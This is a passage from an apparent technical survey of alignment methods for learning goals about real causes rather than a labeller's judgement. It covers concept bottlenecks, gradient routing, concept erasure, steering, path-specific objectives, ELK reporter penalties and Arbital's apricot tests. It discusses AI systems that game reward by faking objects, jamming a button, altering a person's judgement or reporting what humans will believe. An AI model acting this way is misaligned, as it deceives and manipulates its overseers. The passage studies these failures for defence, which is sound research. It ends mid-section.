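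The new variables are also independent and have the same distribution. Although $u_1$ and $u_2$ each mix the two original causes, they can produce any observations that $z_1$ and $z_2$ can, so no amount of data will show which pair is the real one.

In experiments, Locatello and colleagues found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without supervision, and disentangling did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the standard measures of disentangling do not always agree.

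Interventions can help distinguish the original variables from the mixed ones. Suppose that in a second data set an intervention has shifted $z_1$ by 2 and left $z_2$ unchanged. Both $u_1$ and $u_2$ have then shifted by about 1.4. If the designers know that only one cause changed, they can reject the mixed pair. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews several results of this kind. Some require knowing only that each intervention affected one variable, not which one. Others use observations from before and after an intervention, or sequences over time.

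*Beyond identifiability* (2026) lowers the number of data sets, or environments, required. Under its assumptions, that number needs to grow only in proportion to $\log d$, where $d$ is the number of hidden variables, even if each intervention affects several unknown variables at once. So few might be enough because variables can be told apart by which environments changed them. Ten environments allow $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different patterns of change, enough to give each of 1,000 variables its own. A number that grows more slowly than $\log d$ would not be enough, even for someone who could observe every variable and knew every intervention's targets.

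These are mainly mathematical guarantees, and they hold only for data that fit the assumed model. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026), which allows hidden causes to combine into observations in very general ways, describes its primary focus as identifiability theory. Such theory does not show that a method works on a large image or language model.

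The guarantee in *Beyond identifiability* also does not fix the order of the variables. A learner could recover the strawberry and User2's judgement as separate variables without anyone knowing which is which. The designers could find out by replacing User2 with another labeller and keeping everything else the same, since the variable that changes should be the labeller's judgement. The running example has only one labeller, and she treats every plastic strawberry the same way. Her judgement never varies independently of the object, so the data provide no basis for separating the two.

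### Training the network to follow a causal diagram

Designers can also choose the causal model themselves and train the network to match it. One version, *interchange intervention training* (Geiger et al., 2022), starts with a causal diagram and a choice of which activations will represent each variable.

Suppose the strawberry data include some scenes that the labeller judged from a webcam picture and others that she judged with the object in her hand. The diagram has one variable for the object (real, plastic or other) and one for the way she judged it. It gives a positive label to real strawberries, and to plastic ones that she judged from the webcam. The designers reserve one group of activations, $A$, for the object, and train as follows:

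1. Take two scenes, a base and a source. The base might be a scarf that she judged from the webcam, and the source a plastic strawberry that she judged in her hand. Both have a negative label.
2. Run the network on the source and save the activations in $A$.
3. Run it on the base, but replace the activations in $A$ with the saved ones.
4. Make the same replacement in the diagram. It now describes a plastic strawberry judged from the webcam, so the label should be positive.
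5. Adjust the network's parameters so that its output moves towards that label.

If $b$ is the base, $s$ the source, $N$ the network, $C$ the causal diagram and $V$ the variable for the object, the loss for one pair is

$$\ell\big(N_{A \leftarrow A(s)}(b),\; C_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)\big)$$

The network can't succeed by memorising labels, because the correct answer differs from the labels of both scenes. If it gives the right answer for every possible pair, then $A$ acts as the object variable in its computation. Geiger and colleagues tried the method on tasks with images, navigation instructions and logical relations between sentences, and reported better results than with ordinary training.

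The procedure gives the designers the known location they wanted, but it requires more information about the training scenes. To work out the correct answer in step 4, they must know that the source contains a plastic strawberry. They could use the scenes they have checked, and 200 checked scenes would provide 39,800 ordered pairs. But only about four of those scenes would contain a plastic strawberry, so almost all the useful pairs would reuse the same few objects.

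### Concept bottlenecks and what leaks through them

A *concept bottleneck model* builds the known location into the network's architecture. In Koh and colleagues' 2020 version, a first network $g$ predicts a list of concepts that people have named, and a second network $f$ predicts the label from these concepts alone. They tried it on knee X-rays and on photographs of birds. For the birds, the concepts were features such as wing colour. A person can inspect the predicted concepts and correct any that are wrong before $f$ uses them.

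Designers can train the two networks separately or together. Joint training minimises

$$\ell_y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda\, \ell_c\big(g(x), c\big)$$

where $y$ is the label, $c$ is the correct value of the concept and $\lambda$ sets how much the concept counts. For the strawberry learner, the only concept might be "there is a strawberry on the pedestal", and the label would be the button press.

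The bottleneck works as intended if the concept is a yes or no. But networks usually pass on a score between 0 and 1, which can encode more than one fact. Suppose the first network gives real strawberries 0.95, plastic ones 0.30 and everything else 0.05. If we count scores above 0.5 as "strawberry", the concept is correct in every scene. But the second network can use a threshold of 0.2, which groups plastic strawberries with real ones, and reproduce all of the labeller's mistakes.

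| What the strawberry variable holds | Scenes where it matches the truth | Labels the second network can reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, for real strawberries | 10,000 | 9,800 |
| Yes or no, for anything the labeller accepts | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| A score, with plastic strawberries at 0.30 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The last row is an example of *concept leakage*, in which information enters a variable meant to stand for something else. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) found that learned concepts carried information beyond what their names described, and that the natural remedies did not fully work.

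We can express the size of the leak in bits. In the version of the running example with 5,000 real strawberries, 200 plastic ones and 4,800 other scenes, someone who knows only whether there is a strawberry is left with about 0.12 bits of uncertainty per scene about the label, or 1,210 bits in total. The leaky score removes all of this uncertainty.

Raising $\lambda$ reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it. Even if someone had checked every scene, moving the plastic strawberries from 0.05 to 0.30 would add only about 88 bits to the logarithmic concept loss. Joint training would still make this change unless $\lambda$ were above about 14. At a higher $\lambda$, the network could move them only to 0.10, which adds about 16 bits. The second network would then need a finer threshold, but it would still receive the information.

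Forcing every concept to be a plain yes or no prevents this, but with several concepts the network can misuse one of them. Suppose a second concept is "there is a leaf in the picture". The network could get this concept wrong in exactly the 200 scenes with a plastic strawberry, and the combination of answers could then identify those scenes. The leaf concept's accuracy would fall by only 2 percentage points, which few people would find suspicious.

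If the designers train the first network only on checked concepts and then freeze it, the labeller's mistakes can't affect the concept. They can use the strawberry variable as their answer and ignore the predicted button press. But then the learner learns about strawberries only from the checked scenes, and the other labels only train it to predict how the labeller responds.

### Sending the wrong labels to another part of the network

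*Gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, controls which part of the network learns from which examples. In its simplest form it changes one term in the formula for gradient descent:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \tau\, m(x) \odot \nabla \ell$$

The mask $m(x)$ contains a number for each parameter, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Where the mask is zero, the example leaves the parameter unchanged. The designers might reserve one part of the network for the object and another for the labeller, and let scenes with a known plastic strawberry change only the labeller's part. Every prediction still uses the whole network.

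Cloud and colleagues used the method to split an image network's internal code between two groups of digits, to confine chosen knowledge in language models to one region, and to separate behaviours in an agent. They found that it could work even when they marked only some of the relevant examples, through a process they call *absorption*. Once the reserved region has learned to handle the marked examples, it also responds to similar unmarked ones. That leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, which makes the rest less likely to learn the same thing.

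Absorption could help the strawberry learner. If the designers knew of only 50 of the 200 plastic strawberries, correcting those labels would leave the other 150 wrong. With routing, the 50 marked scenes could teach the labeller's part to accept plastic strawberries, and that part would then account for many of the other 150 labels too.

But keeping bad examples away from the object's part does not teach it to reject plastic. It still learns from thousands of real strawberries, and "red and strawberry-shaped" fits all of them. If it learned that rule, it would accept plastic copies without ever having learned from a wrong label. To prevent this, the designers need to train the object's part on some correctly labelled plastic strawberries.

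A later variant, *Selective Gradient Masking* (2025), applies the idea to language model pretraining. It was designed to remove dangerous knowledge, and it was more robust to errors in marking examples than filtering the training data was. However, knowledge of a subject is easier to mark than a mistaken judgement, because a text's topic is usually clear from the text.

### The hidden model of User2

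Yudkowsky worries most that a learner barred from using its model of User2 might hide such a model in its concept of a strawberry. His complexity cap addresses this worry. He compares it to what he calls the *nearest unblocked* problem, in which a system barred from one solution finds the most similar one that nobody has ruled out. He thinks the danger arises once the learner is much more advanced than it was in training.

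Concept leakage shows that the mechanism doesn't require advanced intelligence. The label loss rewards any information about the labeller's mistakes, and a variable with spare capacity can carry it. The information that leaks in small networks is usually much simpler than a model of a person's mind. In the strawberry example, it only has to distinguish plastic from everything else that is not a strawberry.

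Besides the cap on complexity, Yudkowsky suggests several safeguards, including an algorithm that detects when a variable near the start of the causal chain begins to contain information that belongs further along. Such an algorithm could catch the leaky score by testing it only on scenes that contain no strawberry, where the score should not help to predict the button. In a checked sample of 500 scenes, about 250 would contain no strawberry, and the ten or so of those with plastic strawberries would stand out if they scored 0.30 while the rest scored 0.05.

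In this test, a plastic strawberry could score higher than a scarf even if the strawberry variable describes only the object, because the plastic one looks more like a strawberry and the learner may be unsure what it is. A better check is to train a second copy of the learner on labels from someone who is not fooled by plastic. If the variable describes only the object, it should give the same scores in both copies. This check is informative only if the two labellers make different mistakes.

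Gradient routing is the closest practical method to Yudkowsky's single node for User2. It provides a place for inferences about her, and absorption draws similar inferences towards it. But it can gather only what someone can recognise as being about her. The clause "or a plastic copy of one" looks like ordinary knowledge about objects, so it could easily stay outside her node.

Yudkowsky also suggests that the variables in the causal model might be too coarse to hide complicated content. Yes-or-no concepts are one example. When "this is a strawberry" and "User2 will accept it" differ, a single binary variable can't represent both. It can still represent the second instead of the first, as in the table's middle row, and only checked scenes reveal the substitution. A binary variable also can't express doubt about a blurred or half-hidden object.

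Each of these safeguards therefore works best when the designers already know what some scenes contain, and the number of such scenes they need depends on how rare the labeller's mistakes are. A bottleneck that passes on only yes or no, trained on checked scenes and then frozen, protects best. But it also prevents the learner from improving its concept of a strawberry later, when the extra knowledge might be useful.

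Yudkowsky proposes testing whether a safeguard lasts with a toy model that introduces new regularities in User2's behaviour, or new ways to reach the button, only at the test stage. This would imitate a learner that gains abilities after its designers have finished checking it. For a bottleneck that continues to learn, the experimenters could add a second camera showing the labeller's desk, keep training on her labels, and measure whether the strawberry score begins to depend on that camera's images.

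## Forbidding the relation to pass through downstream variables

Yudkowsky would exclude relations that are too complicated, and also those that pass through variables "too far causally downstream", such as User2's judgement or the force on the button. Statisticians have a definition of a direct effect, but in the room with the pedestal that definition would exclude the strawberry too.

### Direct effects in the room and in the network

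Write $do(S=1)$ for an intervention that puts a strawberry on the pedestal and $do(S=0)$ for one that puts something else there. The *total effect* of the strawberry on the button is

$$\text{TE} = \Pr(B=1 \mid do(S=1)) - \Pr(B=1 \mid do(S=0))$$

The *controlled direct effect* also fixes the mediator, User2's judgement $J$, at some value $j$:

$$\text{CDE}(j) = \Pr(B=1 \mid do(S=1), do(J=j)) - \Pr(B=1 \mid do(S=0), do(J=j))$$

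Suppose User2 accepts 99 per cent of real strawberries and 2 per cent of everything else, and presses the button whenever she accepts. The total effect is then $0.99 - 0.02 = 0.97$. If we fix her judgement at "strawberry", she presses the button whatever is on the pedestal, so the direct effect is $1 - 1 = 0$. If we fix it at "not a strawberry", she never presses it, and the direct effect is again zero. A strawberry would have a direct effect only if it could affect the button without changing her judgement, for example by rolling off the pedestal onto it.

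A learner restricted to direct effects in this sense would fit a rule in which strawberries make no difference. The ban must therefore restrict the variables the learned rule uses, not the causal path in the room.

The same definitions are useful inside the learner. Let $O$ be the activations that represent the object on the pedestal, $M$ those that represent User2's judgement of it, and $\hat{Y}$ the learner's output. The ban requires that changing $M$ has no effect on the output while $O$ stays fixed:

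$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid do(O=o), do(M=m)) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid do(O=o), do(M=m')) \quad \text{for all } o, m, m'$$

This condition does not limit what $O$ contains, so concept leakage could still defeat it. It also assumes that the designers know where $M$ is.

### Charging for late variables

Christiano and colleagues propose a penalty that does not require finding $M$. The SmartVault's predictor computes the predicted video last. The human simulator has to use that video, while the direct translator can use the variables for the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier. The reporter would choose which activations to use, and the penalty would count all the computation needed to produce them. This is like attaching a question-answering branch to every layer of a network and preferring branches attached to earlier layers.

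Let $A$ be the activations the reporter reads, and let $\text{anc}(A)$ be those activations together with everything the predictor had to compute first. If activation $i$ costs $c_i$ and the reporter's own calculation costs $c_r$, the penalty is

$$\sum_{i \in \text{anc}(A)} c_i + c_r$$

Without the term $c_r$, the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and random numbers, which incur almost no penalty, and work out the rest itself.

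The pseudocode in their appendix combines the two charges. It treats the predictor as a fixed calculation that turns a list of random numbers $\varepsilon$ into the predictor's variables, using one number for each variable. The reporter receives $\varepsilon$, the video so far and the actions, but not the finished state $z$. It has to recompute every variable it wants to use, and the penalty is the computation this takes. Late variables cost more because the reporter must compute the intermediate ones first. (The printed code still passes $z$ to the reporter inside the penalty function, which contradicts the accompanying text and is probably a slip.)

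Suppose the predictor simulates the room in 100 steps. In step 30 a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen he has put in front of the camera, and in step 90 the screen rips. The direct translator can report the theft after 30 steps. The human simulator needs all 100, because a person watching the video would notice something wrong only when the screen rips, and the simulator then still has to run the person's inference. In this case the penalty favours the direct translator.

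### When the belief is settled before the truth

Christiano and colleagues then give a counterexample. If using each further variable counts heavily against a reporter, it does better to go through the predictor's variables gradually and stop once it can justify an answer. A long search for a reason to stop can be worthwhile even if it seldom succeeds.

An honest reporter says "the diamond is there" only once it has established that the diamond will be there, while a bad reporter also says so once it has established that the person will believe it. The bad reporter therefore has more chances to stop early, and it gives the same answers as the honest one whenever the person is right.

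A robber might tamper with the camera in step 10 so that it will show the diamond whatever happens, then steal the diamond later only if nobody can detect it. After step 10, the theft is still uncertain, but the person's belief is already settled. The bad reporter stops there and says that the diamond is safe, while the honest one has to look at later steps.

The order in which a predictor computes things therefore does not reliably show which caused which. In the world, the person forms a belief after the theft, but a predictor may be able to work out the belief first.

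Despite this failure, Christiano and colleagues consider the penalty one of their more promising ones, especially when combined with consistency checks. The bad reporter still has to track whether the diamond is there, so it contains something like a direct translator along with some misleading shortcuts. If the designers knew the shortcuts, they could train a translator to score well when combined with them, then discard the shortcuts. They usually would not know them, so the proposal is to search for information that would let a person, with AI help, do well at the penalised task. This information might include both a translator and shortcuts, and the same person would then use it to give honest answers. The approach depends on first improving the penalties until a typical bad reporter contains a translator, and Christiano and colleagues put the chance of that below 50 per cent.

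This penalty is less suited to the strawberry learner, which has no separate predictor that has already identified what is on the pedestal. The penalty would therefore include the computation needed to detect plastic, and would favour the labeller's mistake just as a plain time penalty would.

### Erasing a concept

Designers can edit the activations so that later layers cannot read a variable, instead of only discouraging the use of it. *LEACE* (2023) does this exactly for linear classifiers, which use a weighted sum of the activations. Let $X$ be the activations and $Z$ a yes-or-no concept, such as "User2 will accept this object". *LEACE* proves that no linear classifier can predict $Z$ better than a constant guess if and only if the average of $X$ is the same for both values of $Z$.

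One half of the proof is short. The usual loss functions are convex, so a linear classifier's average loss is at least as high as it would be if every example were replaced by its group's average. When the two groups have the same average, those replacements are identical, and the classifier can't tell the groups apart.

The method makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change, measured by squared distance:

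$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

Here $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the directions that vary with $Z$, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no concept.

*LEACE* tested the method on short biographies, erasing gender from the activations of the language model BERT before a classifier predicted each person's profession from them. The gap in the table measures how much the classifier's accuracy on people in a given profession differs between men and women.

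| Activations | Accuracy on professions | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After erasure | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After erasure, with the classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting the classifier brought back about two thirds of the gap that erasure had removed, even though no linear classifier could detect gender itself. This is a bad sign for the strawberry learner, which would keep adjusting to the labeller's labels after any erasure.

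Editing one layer also leaves the concept available in others. *LEACE* therefore introduces *concept scrubbing*, which edits every layer in order, fitting each edit to activations that the previous edits changed. Scrubbing parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from a 7-billion-parameter language model raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, presumably because it damaged more of the other information. Erasing a concept that the network uses widely can therefore substantially worsen its predictions, even when the edit is precise.

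*LEACE* suggests scrubbing a forbidden concept during training, so that the network learns without access to it. It leaves open whether gradient descent would evade this by storing the concept nonlinearly. It also conjectures that no edit can stop every nonlinear predictor from recovering the concept without destroying other information, unless the editor knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a network could store the concept in something like a cipher.

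### What to erase in the strawberry data

Choosing the concept is harder than applying the formula. Take the version of the running example with 5,000 real strawberries, 200 plastic ones and 4,800 other scenes. Suppose the learner has one activation that is 1 for real strawberries and another that is 1 for plastic ones, and that both are otherwise 0. Erasing a concept removes one direction from the two-dimensional space of these activations, which leaves one number per scene. The table gives that number, up to a scale factor and an added constant, for three choices of concept.

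| Scenes | "User2 accepts it" erased | "It is plastic" erased | "It is plastic" erased using only non-strawberries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 real strawberries | −0.04 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 plastic strawberries | 1 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 4,800 other scenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, the accepted objects add up to $5{,}000 \times (-0.04) + 200 \times 1 = 0$, so their average equals that of the rejected ones. Ordinary linear training would give this column no weight, but a nonlinear learner could apply two cut-offs to it and reproduce all 10,000 labels. Erasure has also reduced the difference between a strawberry and a scarf from 1 to 0.04, because User2's verdict agrees with the truth in 98 per cent of scenes and erasing the verdict removes most of the truth.

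*Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns that a linear score can still rank cases when the averages are equal. Here, it ranks every real strawberry below every rejected object. The same paper describes SPLINCE, a method that preserves the relationship between the activations and the task label while erasing a concept. With only two activations, SPLINCE would only rescale the remaining number.

Erasing "it is plastic" leaves plastic strawberries halfway between the other two groups. Training on the labeller's labels would choose a cut-off of 0.25, which reproduces her mistakes, rather than 0.75, which gives the true labels.

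Only the last column makes her mistakes impossible to reproduce, because plastic strawberries and scarves become identical. The condition applies within a true class, not across the whole data set. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* contrasts this kind of constraint with global erasure. To impose the condition, the designers need non-strawberries that someone has checked, including some plastic ones. The learner also needs an activation that already separates real strawberries from plastic copies.

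### Removing a concept during training

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed *concept ablation fine-tuning*, which removes an unwanted concept while a pretrained model learns from new data. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that represent the concept, each activation vector $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - VV^{\top}h$$

The same removal applies to the gradient, so training cannot use those directions to improve the model's answers. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that erasing a concept by steering along a single direction is a special case of LEACE when the activations are uncorrelated, with zero mean and equal variance.

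In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested a version of concept ablation in nine set-ups with several families of language model. In each set-up, the training answers combined a trait the model should learn with one it should not. One data set, for example, contained reckless advice about extreme sports, written in French. The model was meant to learn to answer in French without picking up the broader harmful behaviour that such advice can induce. On average, concept ablation gave a worse trade-off between the two traits than either inoculation prompting or steering.

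Their own method, the *inoculation adapter*, has three steps:

1. Train a small set of extra weights, an adapter, on examples of the unwanted trait alone.
2. Freeze this adapter and attach it to the model while a second adapter learns from the mixed data.
3. Discard the first adapter and keep the second.

The frozen adapter already produces the unwanted trait, so training pushes the second adapter less towards learning it. Adapters with random weights gave no protection, and adapters for an unrelated trait gave much less. Taking the examples in step 1 from a different source than the mixed data did not noticeably weaken the effect. In the strawberry example, the designers could train the first adapter to accept plastic copies of other fruit, then attach it while the learner fits User2's labels.

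The plain adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits but also weakened wanted ones. A variant with a *gate*, which learns when and how strongly to apply the frozen adapter, kept more of the wanted traits. A gate would probably matter for the strawberry learner, whose labels are wrong in only 2 per cent of scenes. Riché and colleagues caution that their confidence intervals are wide, so the size of the advantage over steering and prompting is uncertain.

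They also found that a model trained with inoculation prompting can still show the unwanted trait when given prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt or even negate it. The plain adapter produced no new triggers of this kind in their main tests. An automated search for harmful prompts also found none, though they call this weak evidence.

### Steering towards the unwanted trait

*Preventative steering*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds the unwanted concept to the activations during training instead of removing it. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, studied how it works. To find a direction for an "evil" persona, they averaged a model's activations over evil responses and subtracted the average over responses that were not evil. They then added this vector $v$ at one layer throughout fine-tuning:

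$$\tilde{h} = h + \epsilon v$$

and left it out afterwards. With the vector in place the activations already lean towards the trait, which changes what the training data push the weights to learn.

In the main calibration, the training responses were evil and written in all capitals. A selective method would have kept the model from learning to be evil but let it learn to write in capitals.

| Training | "Evil" score (0–100) | Answers in capitals |
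|---|---|---|
| No steering | 91.9 | 99.4% |
| Steering with $\epsilon = 2$ | 37.5 | 50.8% |

Steering thus also blocked about half of the harmless habit. Stronger steering almost completely blocked the evil trait, but the model then hardly learned to write in capitals. A strawberry learner might similarly lose useful features it learns from the same labels.

Grant and colleagues also trained without a steering vector, instead changing the part of the gradient that lies along the evil direction in every layer. They measured the evil score after one pass through the data.

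| Training signal along the evil direction | "Evil" score |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 |
| Removed | 89.6 |
| Forced to strengthen the trait | 96.1 |
| Forced to weaken the trait | 0.5 |

Removing the signal made almost no difference, so training must have been able to produce the trait in other ways. This counts against any ban that blocks only one direction. Forcing the signal to oppose the trait did work, but doing so for more than one pass made the model incoherent.

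Steering can have the same opposing effect. At the start of training, the gradient pushed activations further along the evil direction without steering, but pushed them back when the vector was applied at $\epsilon = 2$. After training, the steered model's own activations lay less far along that direction than they did before it saw any evil data.

This may help with a learner that already relies on the labeller's habits. When Grant and colleagues started from a model with a strong evil trait and kept training it on evil data, steering lowered the final score by 61.0 points compared with no defence. Inoculation prompting lowered it by 0.7 points, though it did somewhat better in milder cases with a single fixed prompt.

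Steering did not work for every trait. On the same model, it reduced a tendency to invent facts only from 99.3 to 86.0, and on a smaller model it had almost no effect on this tendency. Measuring the gradient before training helped predict some failures, but not all.

Training can also adapt to the steering. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found that a steering vector had less effect on a model that had been trained with it. The paper suggests that when steering at one layer conflicts with the training data, the model learns to bypass the steering. Steering worked better when it accounted for the unwanted trait in the data than when it was used to amplify a wanted trait that conflicted with the data.

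Neither Riché and colleagues nor Grant and colleagues tried to remove a model of the labeller. The closest trait they tested was sycophancy, since a sycophantic answer depends on what the user believes. The match is imperfect because the user states a belief in the prompt, while a learner has to infer User2's judgement from the scene. In a test by Riché and colleagues on a model not yet trained to follow instructions, only the inoculation adapters suppressed sycophancy, and only partly. Grant and colleagues used an instruction-trained model, and a sycophancy vector at $\epsilon = 1.5$ lowered the score from 94.1 to 56.2.

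Preventative steering adds the same vector to every example, which suits data where every answer shows the unwanted trait. In the strawberry data, a constant push towards "User2 will accept it" would also affect the 4,800 scenes with another object or an empty pedestal, all of which she rejects. Training would have to correct for the push in these scenes, which make up 48 per cent of the data.

### Objectives that exclude some causal paths

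An AI that acts in the room could also change User2 or bypass her. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, therefore apply the restriction to causal paths in the world. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example.

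An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if being able to set that variable independently would change the reward it can achieve. In a causal graph with a single decision, this is possible only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the reward. The remedy is to calculate the reward as if that chain were cut. Let $a$ be the action under consideration, $\bar{a}$ a default action, $\pi$ the policy the agent will follow afterwards and $Z$ the delicate variables. The agent maximises

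$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,a,\,Z_{\bar{a}}}$$

which is the reward that $a$ would bring if the delicate variables took the values they would have had under $\bar{a}$.

In one of their test environments, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates the short path as if the person were still there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path.

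In the pedestal example, suppose the reward is 1 when the button goes down and the default action is to do nothing, which leaves the pedestal empty. The result depends heavily on which variables the designers treat as delicate.

| What the AI does | Ordinary reward | Reward with User2's judgement held at its default | Reward with her standards, and anything else that could press the button, held at their defaults |
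|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches a real strawberry | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Makes a convincing plastic one | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alters User2's brain so that she accepts an empty pedestal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sends a robot to press the button | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the designers hold User2's judgement fixed, nothing on the pedestal can earn a reward, for the same reason that the controlled direct effect was zero. The AI can then earn a reward only by using a robot to press the button. If the designers instead hold fixed her standards and the other ways to press the button, the AI has no incentive to manipulate or bypass her. But it still earns a reward for a plastic strawberry, which fools her without changing her standards. A path-specific objective can therefore protect the labeller from interference, but the AI still needs the right concept of a strawberry.

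The designers also need a causal graph that separates the delicate variables from the rest, and a way to observe them, which is difficult for beliefs. They then have to estimate how the delicate variables would have developed by default. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to do this by simulating a policy that the designers trust. If that is impossible, the designers can assume a rule for how the delicate variables usually change, or keep them at their starting values. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, or the incentive returns. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone cannot determine effects along selected paths, so the designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

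Even if all this succeeds, the agent may change a delicate variable as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a system that recommends articles to users, whose interest in a topic grows whenever they see an article on it. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to the training time. But preferences still drifted, and did so somewhat even when recommendations were random. In Yudkowsky's room, an AI with no incentive to change User2's standards might still change them by showing her so many oddly shaped strawberries that she becomes less strict.

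## Testing which relation was learned

Accuracy on ordinary scenes hardly distinguishes the two relations, so designers need test cases where the labeller gives the wrong label and someone knows the right one.

### Held-out disagreements

In the running example, the designers can put 500 plastic strawberries on the pedestal, record the scenes and keep the recordings out of training. They don't need the labeller for this, since they know what each object is.

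Suppose the learner answers "not a strawberry" in 450 of the 500 scenes. Its rate of direct answers is 90 per cent, and the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{500}} \approx 0.026$$

or 2.6 percentage points either way. If the learner never gives the labeller's answer, the same formula yields a margin of zero, which can't be right for a finite test. The designers should instead look for the highest error rate $p$ that could still plausibly produce a clean result:

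$$(1-p)^{500} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.006$$

They can then be 95 per cent confident that the learner accepts fewer than about 0.6 per cent of plastic strawberries like these.

Both calculations assume that the 500 results are independent, and that assumption can make a large difference. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a detector for AI runs that reach their answer by a defective process. The detector raised no false alarms in 207 results, some of them repeats. The upper bound on its false-alarm rate would be 1.4 per cent if all 207 were independent, but it was 4.0 per cent when the paper counted groups of related results and about 11 per cent when it counted separate claims. Similarly, if the 500 scenes show only 25 different plastic strawberries and the learner treats every view of an object alike, the bound rises from 0.6 to about 11 per cent.

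The bound also covers only objects picked in the same way as the test objects. An AI that searches for something the learner will accept picks them differently. If the learner accepts 0.6 per cent of plastic designs, a search through 1,000 independent designs has a 99.8 per cent chance of finding at least one that the learner accepts.

Plastic strawberries alone are not enough, because a learner that rejects everything would get all 500 right. So would a learner that has merely found out about moulding seams. The designers therefore need other objects too:

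| Test object | Truth | Rule that copies the labeller | Rule "red, strawberry-shaped, no seam" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strawberry | yes | yes | yes |
| Plastic copy with a seam | no | yes | no |
| Wax copy without a seam | no | yes | yes |
| White strawberry that the labeller rejects | yes | no | no |

The wax copies must differ from the real objects in some other way that shows up in the learner's input, or no rule could get them right. Examining the failures one by one also helps. If all 50 failures in the first test involve one manufacturer's product, the learner is nearly perfect on the other brands and useless on that one, so the 90 per cent figure doesn't describe its performance on either. Designers who use the test to choose between saved versions of the learner need fresh objects for the final estimate.

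A learner that passes on every row may still fail on kinds of object that nobody tested, because Friedl and colleagues prove that an agent can be right throughout training and follow its evaluator afterwards.

### Yudkowsky's toy tests

The toy model that Yudkowsky sketched, with regular mistakes by User2 and new ways to press the button after training, would test a learner's actions as well as its labels. In his page on causal goals, Yudkowsky lists what a convincing demonstration would need. The algorithm must

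- have a causal model of its environment;
- be able to learn concepts at any level of that model, including raw sense data;
- be able to learn a goal and pursue it;
- be able to fool its own senses or make fake objects;
- pursue only the goal about the cause, even when it could fool itself.

The second and fourth requirements keep the test from being trivial. Without them, an algorithm could pass only because it can't represent "the camera shows a strawberry" or can't put a picture in front of the camera.

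Arbital's *Environmental goals*, a page on the wiki that hosted Yudkowsky's articles, works out a version with an apricot on a plate. Variables $E_{1,t}, \dots, E_{n,t}$ describe the environment at time $t$, and $E_{1,t}$ is 1 when the apricot is there. The agent receives a complicated percept $S_t$, which plays the part of the camera, and a reward $R_t$. It responds with an action $A_t$. In training, the designers restrict its actions to a narrow range. Only the first $m$ variables can change within this range, and

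$$E_{m+1,t} = \dots = E_{n,t} = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; R_t = E_{1,t}$$

so the reward arrives exactly when there is an apricot. Then the range widens. The agent can now change the other variables, and some of them produce a reward without an apricot, more easily than before. Arbital expects current training methods to produce an agent that switches to the easier reward.

To illustrate what the experimenters would have to measure, suppose the agent manages to place an apricot 60 per cent of the time in training. It then gains a better arm, which would raise this to 90 per cent, and a fully reliable way to jam the button.

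| Agent | Apricots in training | Apricots afterwards | Reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the apricot | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Pursues the reward | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Has stopped learning | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The training column is the same for all three. The number of apricots must rise for an agent to pass, so Arbital excludes agents that avoid cheating only because someone switched off their learning. The percept must also have no part that always matches the apricot and that the agent can't tamper with. Otherwise, a successful agent may have learned a goal about that part.

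One suggested solution adds a second signal $Q$, which marks rewards that the agent obtained by fake means. The designers widen the agent's range of actions several times with $Q$ on, then several more times with it off, and check whether the agent still avoids new ways to cheat. Yudkowsky comments on the page that this is closer to something people could try with existing software, but he suspects that it might only teach the agent not to interfere with its own reward. He expects that an agent that had identified the apricot as its goal would keep pursuing apricots even if somebody else tampered with the button. This is a useful extra test, because an agent trained only not to tamper has no reason to pass it.

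Arbital marks the apricot problem as untested. The benchmarks below cover parts of it, with regular mistakes, faked evidence and changes after training. However, they mostly test classifiers on fixed examples, so none of the systems tested can learn to press a button.

### Faked measurements

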